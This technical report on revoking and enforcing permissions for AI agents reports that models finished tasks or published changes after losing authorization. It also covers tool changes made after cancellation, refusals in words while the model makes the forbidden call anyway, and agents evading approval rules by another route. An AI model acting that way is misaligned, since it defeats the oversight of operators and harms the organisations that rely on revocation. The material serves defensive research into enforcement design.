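The same method could protect the Database Admins group. After withdrawing the agent's right to edit the group, the directory would store a token with the group, and the permission check for every later edit would have to use data at least as recent as the token. This would slow fewer checks than demanding the newest data for every request, because most could still use a nearby copy. However, every application has to store and send the tokens correctly, and a check may have to wait for a copy to catch up or contact one farther away. If an application leaves out the token, Zanzibar may check the request against data that predates the withdrawal.

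### Checking at the moment of effect

None of these methods closes the gap between a check and the change. Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the service that makes a change checks the permission and makes the change in one indivisible step. A withdrawal before this step blocks the change, and no withdrawal can fall between the check and the change. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp call the race between a withdrawal and a request unavoidable, and want enforcement points to require current information before they act.

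A check that only confirms an approval still exists can allow a change which that approval doesn't cover. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone approves the change again but later withdraws that second approval. A check that looks at each fact separately would allow the change, because the first approval is still active and version 8 is current, even though the remaining approval covers only version 7. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single, complete justification in which the approval, the version and the exact change all match.

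Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would stop a task once their permission was withdrawn. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In each of 36 runs, the agent lost its authority partway through the task. Depending on the run, it received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task without permission.

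| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The first column is a little unfair to the models, since they had no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 runs. The last column is more informative, since every model could have asked and only GPT regularly did. Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change before a notice could arrive. Telling an agent about a withdrawal is worthwhile, but a company still needs a check that works when the agent ignores the notice.

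In another test, agents fixed software bugs and published the results. When the publishing service checked only that the files were unchanged, GPT, Sonnet and Fable still published to the live system after losing permission in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the permission as it published, none did. In 11 of these 12 runs, the agents instead published to a test system, for which they had separate permission and instructions. A refusal therefore doesn't have to end useful work if the company has planned an alternative.

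The extra check took less than a millisecond on average in a process lasting about 50 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that the service making the change must support the check, and a company cannot rewrite AWS or an application it rents. He and Yu's broker checks immediately before contacting AWS, so it would miss a withdrawal made in the short time the request is on its way.

Even in Santos-Grueiro's design, a withdrawn permission can still work briefly if one service holds the approvals and another makes the changes. The approval service issues a single-use reservation for one exact change, and the other service accepts it until it expires. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, a withdrawn permission could remain usable for 11 seconds. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) discusses the same problem for calls already under way, which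 may need another check right before they take effect.

### Rereading the rules and refusing valid work

Stricter checks can also refuse changes that the current policy allows. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured both this error and the opposite one, allowing actions that the current policy forbids. Teams of two, four or eight agents proposed actions while the policy changed, sometimes from permitting an action to refusing it and sometimes the reverse. The researchers tested each method on 240 cases, and the current policy permitted the action in 120 of them.

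| Method | Wrong actions carried out (of 240 cases) | Permitted actions carried out (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the stored policy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread the current policy | 1 | 120 |
| Reread, then check the version | 0 | 83 |

Every case reversed a permission, so the stored policy was always wrong. It allowed actions that had just been forbidden and blocked ones that had just been permitted. Rereading the policy fixed nearly all of these errors. The version check then tested whether each proposed action was correctly tied to the current policy version and to the record of the proposal's origin. It stopped the one remaining wrong action but also rejected 37 permitted ones.

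Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the change. A company may accept 37 delays to prevent one mistaken grant of administrator rights, particularly if a person can review the rejected requests, but it probably should not do so for access to a shared calendar. The benefit is also hard to estimate, because one wrong action in 120 forbidden cases is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.02% to nearly 5%.

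All 37 rejected proposals were valid under the policy version the agents had read, so the rejections do not show that the agents misunderstood the policy. Better records linking each proposal to its policy might recover many of them. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the agent what was wrong with its outdated proposals and gave it one chance to correct them, but none of the corrected proposals passed. When agents started from the current policy, they again completed all 120 permitted actions. An agent whose request fails because of a policy change should therefore start over from the new policy.

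### When the revocation service is down

Every remedy that requires current information needs a rule for when that information is unavailable. Bucci and colleagues recommend failing closed by default. They accept failing open for emergency access, safety-critical systems and other cases where refusal would do more harm than continuing, provided someone has designed and justified the exception.

A rough calculation shows how the answer depends on the change. Let *q* be the probability that someone has withdrawn the agent's permission, *H* the harm if the agent acts without permission, and *B* the harm if the system blocks a valid action. Failing open is better when

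*q* × *H* < (1 − *q*) × *B*

Suppose wrongly isolating a staff laptop costs 8 hours of work, while failing to isolate one when the agent asks costs 500 hours on average, allowing for false alarms. Failing open is then better unless *q* is above about 98%. For administrator rights, suppose a wrong grant costs 500 hours and delaying a valid one costs 8. Failing open is then better only if *q* is below about 1.6%. These hours are invented, but the contrast would remain even if they changed a lot.

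Both *q* and *H* may be higher during an attack. An intruder may have shut down the revocation service, and the security team may have just withdrawn the agent's permissions because it suspects the agent. An outage can therefore be a sign that *q* is high. A hijacked agent could also isolate hundreds of laptops, so *H* should include everything it could do during the outage. A limit such as five laptops an hour keeps that harm small, and a cap on the total until the service returns would limit it further. Parakhin's agents have such a cap when they cannot reach the issuer, because they can use their remaining operations but cannot get more.

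An agent handling an emergency may need stronger measures, such as disconnecting the payroll server or restoring an administrator's access. It can prepare the change and page a person who has a break-glass account. The agent should have no access to that account, as in He and Yu's design. If the agent could use it whenever the revocation service was down, an attacker would have good reason to bring the service down.

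Some outages do not trigger a rule to fail closed because the permission checks report no error. In December 2023, AWS had trouble spreading changes to users, roles and policies, according to notices copied in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). Existing permissions kept working. If an administrator had withdrawn an agent's role during those hours, checks could have kept approving its requests from old data.

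Each answer to a permission check should show when the original source last confirmed it so that this failure can be caught, because a lagging copy can send an old answer with a new timestamp. The company can set a maximum answer age for each kind of change, such as a few seconds for administrator rights and an hour for a shared calendar. If the agent is allowed to isolate a laptop without recent information, that action should be flagged in the log so staff can review it once the service is working again.

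## Work and memories that outlive a withdrawn permission

After the analyst withdraws the service desk agent's permission at 11:00, some of what the agent did earlier can still take effect, even if every check works and the agent cannot make another change.

| What survives | Example | Why the withdrawal misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges granted to others | The contractor is still in Helpdesk | Later checks look at his rights, not the agent's |
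| Delegated tasks | A second agent is still setting up accounts | It uses its own credential |
| Queued jobs | A role assignment is waiting in another service's queue | That service has already accepted the request |
| Scheduled triggers | A job adds an engineer to Database Admins every Friday | The scheduler runs the job under its own account |
| Derived credentials | A script has an API key that the agent created | The key works independently of the agent's |
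| Remembered policies | A stored note lets managers skip the second factor | Revoking a permission does not change the note |

Of everything that outlives an agent's withdrawn permission, the access it granted matters most. That access usually lasts until somebody removes it, and a recipient may be able to use it to obtain or grant more.

### Cascading and non-cascading revocation

IBM researchers worked on this problem in System R, a database in which the creator of a table could let other users read it and could also let them pass that right on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) specified that revoking such a right should leave the database as if the grant had never existed. Under this rule, called *cascading revocation*, anyone who received the right from the holder also loses it, unless they have an independent source for it.

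The graph below shows six grants of the right to read the payroll database and pass that right on.

```
owner ---9:00---> agent ---9:20---> reporting tool
  |                 |
 9:10              9:30
  |                 |
  v                 v
engineer --9:50--> contractor --9:40--> backup script
```

At 11:00 the owner revokes the agent's right. Four rules give four different results.

| Holder | Remove everything downstream | Griffiths and Wade's rule | Keep anyone with a surviving path | Non-cascading |
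|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Loses | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| Reporting tool | Loses | Loses | Loses | Keeps |
| Contractor | Loses | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Backup script | Loses | Loses | Keeps | Keeps |

The contractor has an independent source, because the engineer's right never depended on the agent. The backup script loses its access under Griffiths and Wade's rule, because the contractor granted that access at 9:40, when his only source was the agent. If the agent had never had the right, the contractor would have had nothing to pass on. The script would have kept its access if he had waited until 10:00 to grant it.

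The other source of the right has to be independent. A hijacked agent could grant the right to a helper account and have the helper grant it back. Each would then appear to have another source, although both rights came from the agent. Griffiths and Wade therefore trace each chain of grants back to the table's creator.

Cascading revocation can also remove permissions that people still need. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an employee who is promoted and no longer needs some of her old rights. Revoking them with a cascade would also delete the rights she had properly granted to colleagues, and somebody would have to grant them all again. The paper proposes a *non-cascading* option that removes only her own rights. Its model requires every grant to come from someone who still holds the right, so the grants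 she leaves behind need a new grantor.

For an agent, the choice depends on why the company is switching it off. If an attacker controlled it, all its grants are suspect and a cascade is the safer default. If a newer version is replacing it, a cascade would lock out people who need their access. If the company is unsure, it could use an explicit denial, also proposed by Bertino and colleagues, which blocks a holder's rights until the denial is lifted.

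Many companies will not be able to choose between cascading and non-cascading revocation. In the access matrix, the contractor's cell for Helpdesk contains *member* but doesn't record who put it there. A directory that stores memberships this way supports only non-cascading revocation.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

Agents also pass authority to one another, sometimes across company borders. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply the surviving-path rule to them. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the one withdrawn, the agents that should lose their authority are

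reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents that a chain of delegations from a trusted starting point could reach before the withdrawal but not after it.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. In 320 of them, the affected agent had a second source of authority. Removing everything downstream wrongly cut off the agent in all 320, while the surviving-path rule kept it authorised. In all 880 cases where the withdrawn authority had crossed the organisation's border, a cascade that stopped at that border left at least one agent with authority it should have lost.

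These results don't show how often companies would meet either problem, because they follow from the shapes of workflow graphs that Liu and colleagues designed. Shared agents do seem common, though. Of 47 workflow graphs taken from open-source applications, 31 had at least one component that received work from several others.

Access can also survive by mistake when several grants are withdrawn at once. Suppose the security team revokes both of the contractor's grants, one from the agent and one from the engineer. A program that checks each withdrawal against the original graph finds the other grant still in place both times, so it doesn't remove his access. In random graphs, this shortcut missed somebody in about 21% of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tried. Teams often revoke many grants at once during an incident, so the program should delete all the revoked grants before working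 out who still has a path.

### What a list of current access leaves out

All these rules except the non-cascading one need a record of who granted what to whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a list of current permissions is not enough. For example, an agent schedules a data export after a manager agent authorises it to do so, and the company then revokes the manager's right. The export must stop if the exporting agent's authority came only through the manager, but it may go ahead if the company had also authorised that agent directly. Before the revocation, the list of who has access is the same in both cases.

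The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of users. Suppose an owner grants access to the first of N users, and each user grants it to the next. An extra grant that skips at least one user in this chain changes nothing today, because everyone already has access. But if the company later revokes the other grants leading to the person who received it, that person keeps access only if the extra grant exists. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, including those made by the owner, and a complete record has to show which of them exist. For 100 users, the record needs 4,950 yes-or-no facts, which would fit in less than a kilobyte.

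Ordinary software can therefore store these facts without difficulty, but an agent that works from a summary of past events can easily lose them. Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases in which the current permissions and the later revocation were the same but the correct answers were opposite. GPT-5.6 got both answers right in 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history, but in none when given an automatic extract of 256 tokens (a couple of hundred words). The two extracts in each pair were identical, so better reasoning could not have helped.

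Letting models keep their own notes worked better, but they still made many errors. Two open models, Qwen and Gemma, updated notes of up to 1,024 tokens as grants and revocations arrived. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record. That record would have fitted within the same token limit, so the models lost information they had room to keep.

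Choi and colleagues also tested what happens when a model gets the answer wrong. In each of two runs of 128 cases, a Qwen model attempted eight unauthorised actions. In the first run the check was only advisory, and all eight took effect. In the second, a binding check compared each proposal with a trusted record of grants and stopped all eight. The model's judgement was no better in the second run, as it never got both answers right for any pair in either run. A binding check with a perfect record of grants will stop every unauthorised action by design, so the result mainly supports keeping the grant history in a broker instead of in the agent's memory.

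### Changes that arrive after "stop"

An agent's tools can still make changes after an operator cancels its task. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested cancellation in six toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In every one, at least one kind of tool could still make its change after the toolkit had reported the cancellation. Typically, the main program had stopped waiting for the tool but could not interrupt it. In three toolkits, Khan also tried tools written so that Python could interrupt them, and these stopped cleanly.

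The five toolkits that can pause for approval had a similar gap. Suppose an agent asks to add the contractor to a group and, in the same step, emails him login instructions. The pause holds back only the group change, so the email has already gone out by the time a reviewer refuses. In tests with real models on tasks designed to provoke this, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more ordinary benchmark tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the gap did not appear.

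Some tools give operators few ways to stop work in progress. According to *Airlock* (2026), CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps. In A2A, a protocol for handing tasks between agents, an operator has to cancel each task separately, and the protocol does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed.

Stopping an agent can also leave a false record. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which the stop closed a pending approval request, and the model then received a message that someone had denied the request. An agent that resumed work the next day might tell Maria that her request had been refused, when nobody had made a decision.

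Khan's remedy is a gate outside the toolkit, much like a broker, that every change must pass through. In the tests, it blocked all the late changes and added about a millisecond to each permitted one.

### Root-scoped quiescence

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang propose *root-scoped quiescence* as a standard for when a company can safely conclude that an agent's authority has ended. A *root* is an original grant of authority, such as the owner's permission for the service desk agent. The root is quiescent when no protected system will accept another change that relies on it, and the company can account for every such change accepted during the shutdown.

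An agent's work may continue even after the analyst receives a notice that its task has been cancelled, revokes its token and sees its process end. The notice confirms only that one service accepted or attempted the cancellation. Revoking the token doesn't revoke other credentials derived from it, and the process may have sent requests to other services before it ended. For example, if the agent put a role assignment in another service's queue at 10:58, a worker program could still carry it out at 11:05.

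Shutting down the worker as well would be a poor solution, because it may be doing jobs for the payroll team under a different root. Zhu and Wang's procedure closes one root without affecting the others.

1. **Cut.** A central ledger retires the root in one indivisible step. It also fixes the list of systems to check and the list of messages already sent under the root. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under that root, but work already under way can still reach a provider.
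2. **Barriers.** Each provider that can make changes installs its own barrier and refuses any later request that relies on the retired root. A change it accepted before the barrier stands, but the provider must issue a receipt for it.
3. **Matching messages.** Each message on the list must end in exactly one way: the receiving system accepted it, a barrier refused it or it expired. Without this step, two providers could both truthfully report empty queues while a message was travelling between them.
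4. **Shared work.** A job with an independent source of authority can continue, but only after an explicit switch to that source. A job that needed both roots cannot switch.
5. **Verdict.** *Quiescent* means that the evidence is complete and nothing remains open. *Not-Quiescent* means that the evidence shows work still open or a change nobody has accounted for. *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

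An administrator cannot turn either of the last two verdicts into the first by waiting for a timeout.

### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang tried the procedure on 17 cases and fixed the expected outcome of each one beforehand.

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation notice only | 2 | False stop: a late change got through |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | Not-Quiescent |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | Quiescent |
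| Restart, or a process with outdated data | 2 | Quiescent |
| Job switched to another root | 1 | Quiescent |
| Changes accepted before the barrier, with receipts | 1 | Quiescent |
| Open job, or message still in transit | 2 | Not-Quiescent |
| Provider that reports nothing, or missing barrier | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Repeated or conflicting requests for a certificate | 1 | Only the exact repeat accepted |
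| Incomplete authority, unregistered message or reopened message | 3 | Rejected |

All 17 cases came out as expected. The first five are the most informative. In each, a worker tried to make the same kind of change, scheduled before anyone intervened. The change went through after a cancellation notice and after a cut without a barrier. It failed only when there was a barrier, so the barrier is what stops late work.

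A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified. But everything ran on a local test system with no outside provider. The tests show that the procedure can work when every part of the system supplies the evidence it needs. They don't show that Microsoft, AWS or a rented payroll application would supply it.

The mathematical proof that a Quiescent verdict is never wrong has nine assumptions. Roughly, they require that:

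- every new grant goes through the ledger, and a crash cannot revive a retired root;
- each provider's barrier covers every route to a change, and the provider can list everything it accepted before the barrier;
- every task, credential and message carries a reliable record of the root it relies on;
- the list of systems to check is complete.

Two further assumptions, that providers eventually respond and that open work eventually finishes, ensure only that a verdict of Quiescent arrives at some point.

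The last two items on the list are probably the hardest to meet. An agent that uses a shared API key leaves no reliable record of its root. A forgotten webhook (an automatic message that one system sends another when something happens) could make a Quiescent verdict wrong.

A correct verdict also does not undo anything the agent has already done. If the directory does not record which person or agent granted a membership, the contractor's membership in Helpdesk counts as a finished change, and he could still have it after the agent's root is quiescent.

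### Revoked policies in an agent's memory

Agents that work for weeks often keep facts in a memory store and search it before acting. Many stores mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history for auditors. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five such stores keep invalid facts away from the agent.

In one experiment, each system received an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. A model then searched the system's store with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The experiment used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each pairing of scenario and model. No system enforced revocation in every case.

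| Failure | Systems |
|---|---|
| Did not record the revocation when the change arrived as ordinary text | cognee, langmem, mem0 |
| Recorded it but hid the label from the application | Zep |
| Returned the revoked policy even though its label was available | Graphiti by default, mem0 with a non-default setting |

In the two setups in the last row, retrieval returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. The models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They received the text of both policies without the labels, so they had no reliable way to tell which one was in force. More capable models did not do consistently better.

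Some scenarios closely resemble a service desk agent's work. When the store held a revoked instruction to grant access, models still granted access in 63.9% of trials. They waived the second factor in only one of 180 trials and never deleted audit logs. However, the models' instructions explicitly prohibited those last two actions, which also look harmful in themselves, so the results don't show whether the prohibition or the apparent harm made the difference.

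Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the two exposed setups.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Removing revoked facts during the search | 0% |
| Shen and colleagues' guard | 0% |

The action check missed many unsafe actions, even with the unrealistic advantage of receiving the revoked policy's text. The guard removes facts marked as revoked, then looks for contradictions and withholds the older fact. The contradiction check can help when the application sees no label, but less reliably. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, and on several systems it also withheld some policies still in force.

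Filtering out revoked facts stops working once agents store their own decisions. In 356 runs, an agent followed the old policy and stored its decision as a new, valid fact. Later agents searched the same store with the filter on, and 71.6% of them acted unsafely on the first follow-up task and 83.1% on the third. When Graphiti's own software selected which decisions to keep, it discarded most of them, and the rates of unsafe action were between 7.5% and 12.8%.

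A second agent is a weak safeguard if it reads the same memory. Without the filter, a reviewing agent chose the same unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had done so, even though it had not seen the first agent's decision directly. A reviewing agent should therefore get current rules from the policy engine. A permission check alone may not catch the error, because an agent that wrongly grants access based on an old policy may well have permission to grant it.

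### After switching the agent off

None of the systems described here gives an administrator one control that ends everything an agent has started. The administrator can still check most of it by hand if the agent had its own identity.

1. **Credentials.** Retry the agent's old credential with a harmless request at each service until every one refuses it. Then look for keys, tokens and accounts that the agent created, and revoke those nobody can justify.
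2. **Grants.** Search the audit logs for every access change the agent made, and follow each recipient's later changes too. The contractor added himself to Database Admins under his own name, so a search for the agent's name alone would miss it. Each remaining grant needs either removal or a new owner.
3. **Pending work.** List queued jobs, scheduled tasks, webhooks, open approval requests and tasks handed to other agents. Cancel whatever depended only on the agent, and block it at the system that would make the change.
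4. **Memory.** Search the store with ordinary questions, as a new agent would, and see whether revoked policies come back. Quarantine the old agent's notes before a successor reads them.
5. **Late changes.** Save a copy of all permissions at the time of the shutdown and compare it with the current ones later. A job that runs monthly will not show up in a comparison made the next day.

These checks can find leftover work, but they cannot prove that none exists at a provider that reports nothing. Suppose a rented payroll application accepts requests from the agent but offers no list of pending jobs, no way to block them, no expiry time and no receipts. It may have finished every job, or it may still have one that will create a new administrator next Tuesday. If the two cases look identical from outside until then, the correct verdict is Indeterminate. Waiting helps only if the provider guarantees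 a maximum lifetime for pending jobs.

If a pending job needs to change the company's own directory, the company can still make the job fail by revoking the application's access to the directory. If the change would happen entirely inside the application, the administrator can only keep checking who has access there. It is much easier to ask for a job list and a way to block pending work before giving an agent access to the application than after switching the agent off.

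## Policies checked on the wrong thing

A policy check that uses a correct rule and current permissions can still approve a forbidden change if it examines something other than what takes effect. What a check or test examines is its *evaluation surface*, which might be an agent's explanation, a tool's name, a call's parameters or the resulting permissions. This report uses the term as a common label for a problem that researchers describe under several names, including "modality gap", "category error" and "authorization-limited evidence".

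### One group membership, seven surfaces

Suppose a company forbids contractors from administering its production databases. Maria asks the service desk agent to let a contractor answer tickets about late reports, and the agent adds him to a group called Reporting Support. During an outage two years earlier, an engineer placed Reporting Support inside Database Operations, which is inside Database Admins. Members of an inner group inherit the rights of the outer ones, so the contractor immediately becomes a database administrator, whereas with Helpdesk he had to take a further step himself.

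| Surface | What a check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "He needs this group to answer report tickets" | Reasonable |
| Network route | The agent connects to the directory, as its job requires | Allowed |
| Tool name | "Add member to group" | Allowed |
| Parameters | An existing account, an existing group, an end date within the limit | Valid |
| Approval | Maria's manager agreed to this contractor and this group | Matches |
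| The group's own permissions | Read and answer report tickets | Harmless |
| Effective permission | Administrator of every production database | Forbidden |

Each of the first six checks gives a correct result for what it covers. But the company's rule is about the seventh surface, which is the hardest to check because no single request contains it.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's text is the easiest thing to check and one of the least reliable. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models refuse a request in words but make the forbidden tool call anyway. The study tested six models in six fields, including finance, law and IT infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios that requested something forbidden, five of which used tricks to get around a model's safety training. The models received instructions that were neutral, stressed safety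 or encouraged tool use. Including repetitions and harmless control requests, the study produced 17,420 usable runs.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refusal plus forbidden call, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% |
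| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 4% |

The last column totals 219 runs. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 with instructions that encouraged tool use. It made a forbidden call alongside 211 (79.3%) of its 266 refusals in text. Software that checked only for refusals would have recorded all 211 as safe.

Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools. With neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. That range is more relevant to a service desk agent, which has to use tools to do its job.

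The numbers probably overstate the danger in some ways. The tools were imitations that returned everything on request, the models date from early 2026 or before, and most of the scenarios were attacks. Cartagena and Teixeira also judged the text by the model's final message, which came after its tool calls. A model may therefore have fetched a patient's record, recognised the problem and withheld the record, which is better than disclosing it. This order is worse for an access change, because the contractor already has his new rights when the model refuses.

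In one infrastructure run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it, decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production secrets. The controls blocked the request that time. But if a company expects the model to refuse such requests and the model leaves the decision to the company's controls, there may be no working check.

Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data for all six models under neutral instructions. It did not measurably reduce how often the models attempted them, although the experiment could only have detected a drop of about 10 percentage points or more. Enforcement therefore has to work on every call.

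### Routes, parameters and purpose

Checks on network traffic examine actions instead of words, but often too coarsely. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out that a gateway can permit or deny a route, but the parameters are usually what matter. A rule that lets an agent reach the payments service does not limit which payments it makes. A rule that lets the service desk agent call the directory's "add member" function lets it add people to Database Admins as well as to the lunch club group. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds such controls, and their design argument includes no measurements. However, this point follows directly from how gateways work.

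Checking parameters can expose confidential information, such as the reason for an employee's leave, because the company must send the parameters to the policy engine. Refusing every unknown action by default does not prevent this, since the engine may receive the confidential field even if it then refuses the action. The company therefore has to decide separately which fields the engine is allowed to receive.

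A policy can also be checked against the wrong identity. If an agent's software writes the caller's name into the request and the policy engine relies on it, the agent effectively chooses whose permissions apply. Oswal and Cadeddu have the engine use the identity verified cryptographically through the network connection instead.

Even a check on every parameter can miss the combined effect of several changes. An agent might add a contractor to the reporting team and later open the payroll segment to the reporting server. Each change could pass its own rule, yet together they give the contractor a path to salary records. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that network rules cannot catch this because they have no information about the agent's plan, the people and agents who delegated the task, or what happened earlier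 in the session.

In Tallam's design, a "reasoning plane" receives all three and makes a single decision. Four existing kinds of control (network, identity, endpoint and data) then carry it out, and the action stops if a control that must act first cannot do so. The plan is a weak basis for a check because the agent writes it and may not follow it, so Tallam adds checks at later stages, up to the moment of the change. Tests have covered the policy engine but not yet a full system with live agents.

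### Approving one version and carrying out another

An agent usually turns a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the tool calls into one exact operation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, warn that an approval may cover an earlier stage than the one that takes effect. Maria's manager might approve "give the contractor access to report tickets", after which the agent chooses the Reporting Support group. The log would show an approval even though the manager never approved that group.

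Wu and colleagues require every relevant parameter to have a value before anyone decides whether to approve an action. Software then puts the finished action into a standard form and computes a digital fingerprint of it, as in Fatmi's Faramesh design. Approval allows the agent to perform an action with that fingerprint once. If the agent then changes the group, the account or the end date, the fingerprint changes and the agent needs a new decision.

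The designers, who all list a security company in Chengdu as their employer, tested a version for financial transfers. All 49 prepared checks gave the expected result. They also ran 100 trials of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one request succeeded each time. This is good evidence that the single-use rule works in their program. They acknowledge that the tests do not show that the receiving system will carry out the approved action faithfully, or that there is no other way to achieve the same effect.

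Approval rules have a serious weakness that Tallam calls *approval evasion*, in which a rule names one action and the agent reaches the same result through another. If the company requires approval for adding anyone to Database Admins, the agent can add the contractor to Reporting Support without triggering the rule. Tallam proposes requiring approval whenever an action needs a certain power, regardless of which command supplies it. The company can still use exact fingerprints to determine what each approval covers.

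### Verdicts that arrive after the change

Some checks examine the right object too late. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) distinguish *pre-action denial*, which prevents an action, from *post-action denial*, which lets the action run but withholds its result from the agent. Post-action denial is useful when the danger is what the agent might read. It achieves almost nothing for a grant, because the contractor is already in the group. It may even mislead the agent, which might then tell Maria that the request failed or try again with another group.

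A company can install checks in three places. A hook inside the agent's software has access to the most information but needs a separate adapter for each toolkit. A program between the agent and its tools receives every tool call in a structured form, but it doesn't receive reasoning that never leads to a call. A program on the connection to the model provider has to reconstruct actions from raw messages and may not be able to identify which agent took them. Some toolkits don't allow a check to block an action before it runs, so Bhardwaj and colleagues publish a list of where blocking is impossible. Buyers should ask for such a list, because a vendor can advertise "enforcement" for a product that only hides results after the action has run.

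The same rule can also give different results in different parts of a product. In an earlier version of one product, a rule against personal data in the output worked during enforcement. During measurement, another component stored the same information under a differently structured name, so the rule evaluated to false. The rule therefore had two different compliance rates, and neither component reported an error.

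### Mistakes in translation

An action has to be translated into a rule's terms before software can apply the rule. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2027) uses a language model for this step. The model lists the data, tools, recipients and conditions involved in a task, and a fixed program turns the list into a graph. A mathematical solver then looks for forbidden paths, such as one from a secret file to an outside recipient.

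The solver's answer is provably correct for the graph it receives, but the whole system still gave 76 wrong answers across 801 test cases. It blocked 69 harmless actions and allowed 7 forbidden ones. The last column below adds a comparison with a system that blocks everything.

| Test set | Forbidden actions allowed | Harmless actions allowed | Correct decisions | Correct if everything is blocked |
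|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 5 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 2 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 0 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 0 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

FAVA did no better than refusing everything on the first two sets, which describe tasks in ordinary language. It made no mistakes on the other two, which supply structured or labelled evidence. The solver was the same for all four sets, so the poor results come mainly from the translation and from a deliberate choice to block any action whose risk remains unclear.

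Zhang and colleagues group the errors into three types. The model sometimes treated quoted text as the agent's own, for example when it blocked an apology that repeated a customer's insult. It sometimes missed a condition, such as a requirement to run tests first, so the solver had nothing to enforce. It also sometimes described the recipient too coarsely and mistook a safe local operation for an external message.

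With access changes, the third error could also allow a change that should be blocked. If the model wrongly translates "Reporting Support" as "a support group, low privilege", the solver will correctly prove that adding a contractor to a low-privilege group breaks no rule. An agent that changes access should therefore send the directory's own identifiers for accounts and groups, which need no translation.

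### Conclusions from partial records

A check can also go wrong because the agent behind it could read only some of the relevant records. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether agents notice that records are missing. Its 72 invented tasks cover company acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents, and each task has six documents. In 58 of the tasks, the agent isn't allowed to open a document that matters.

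In one task, the agent has to recommend whether an acquisition should go ahead. The documents it can open support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. One of the documents the agent can open states that it leaves out restricted material, so a careful agent could report that its answer is incomplete.

A simple program that answered from the visible documents and ignored the rest gave a misleadingly complete answer in all 58 tasks. Five language models did much better in exploratory tests on the acquisition and audit tasks, with error rates from zero to 28.6%. Claude Haiku had the highest rate, making the error in 6 of 21 incomplete acquisition tasks. GPT-4o made it once in the same 21, and the other three models never did. The models are old, but the tasks may also be easier than real ones because the agent can see from the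 files that something is missing.

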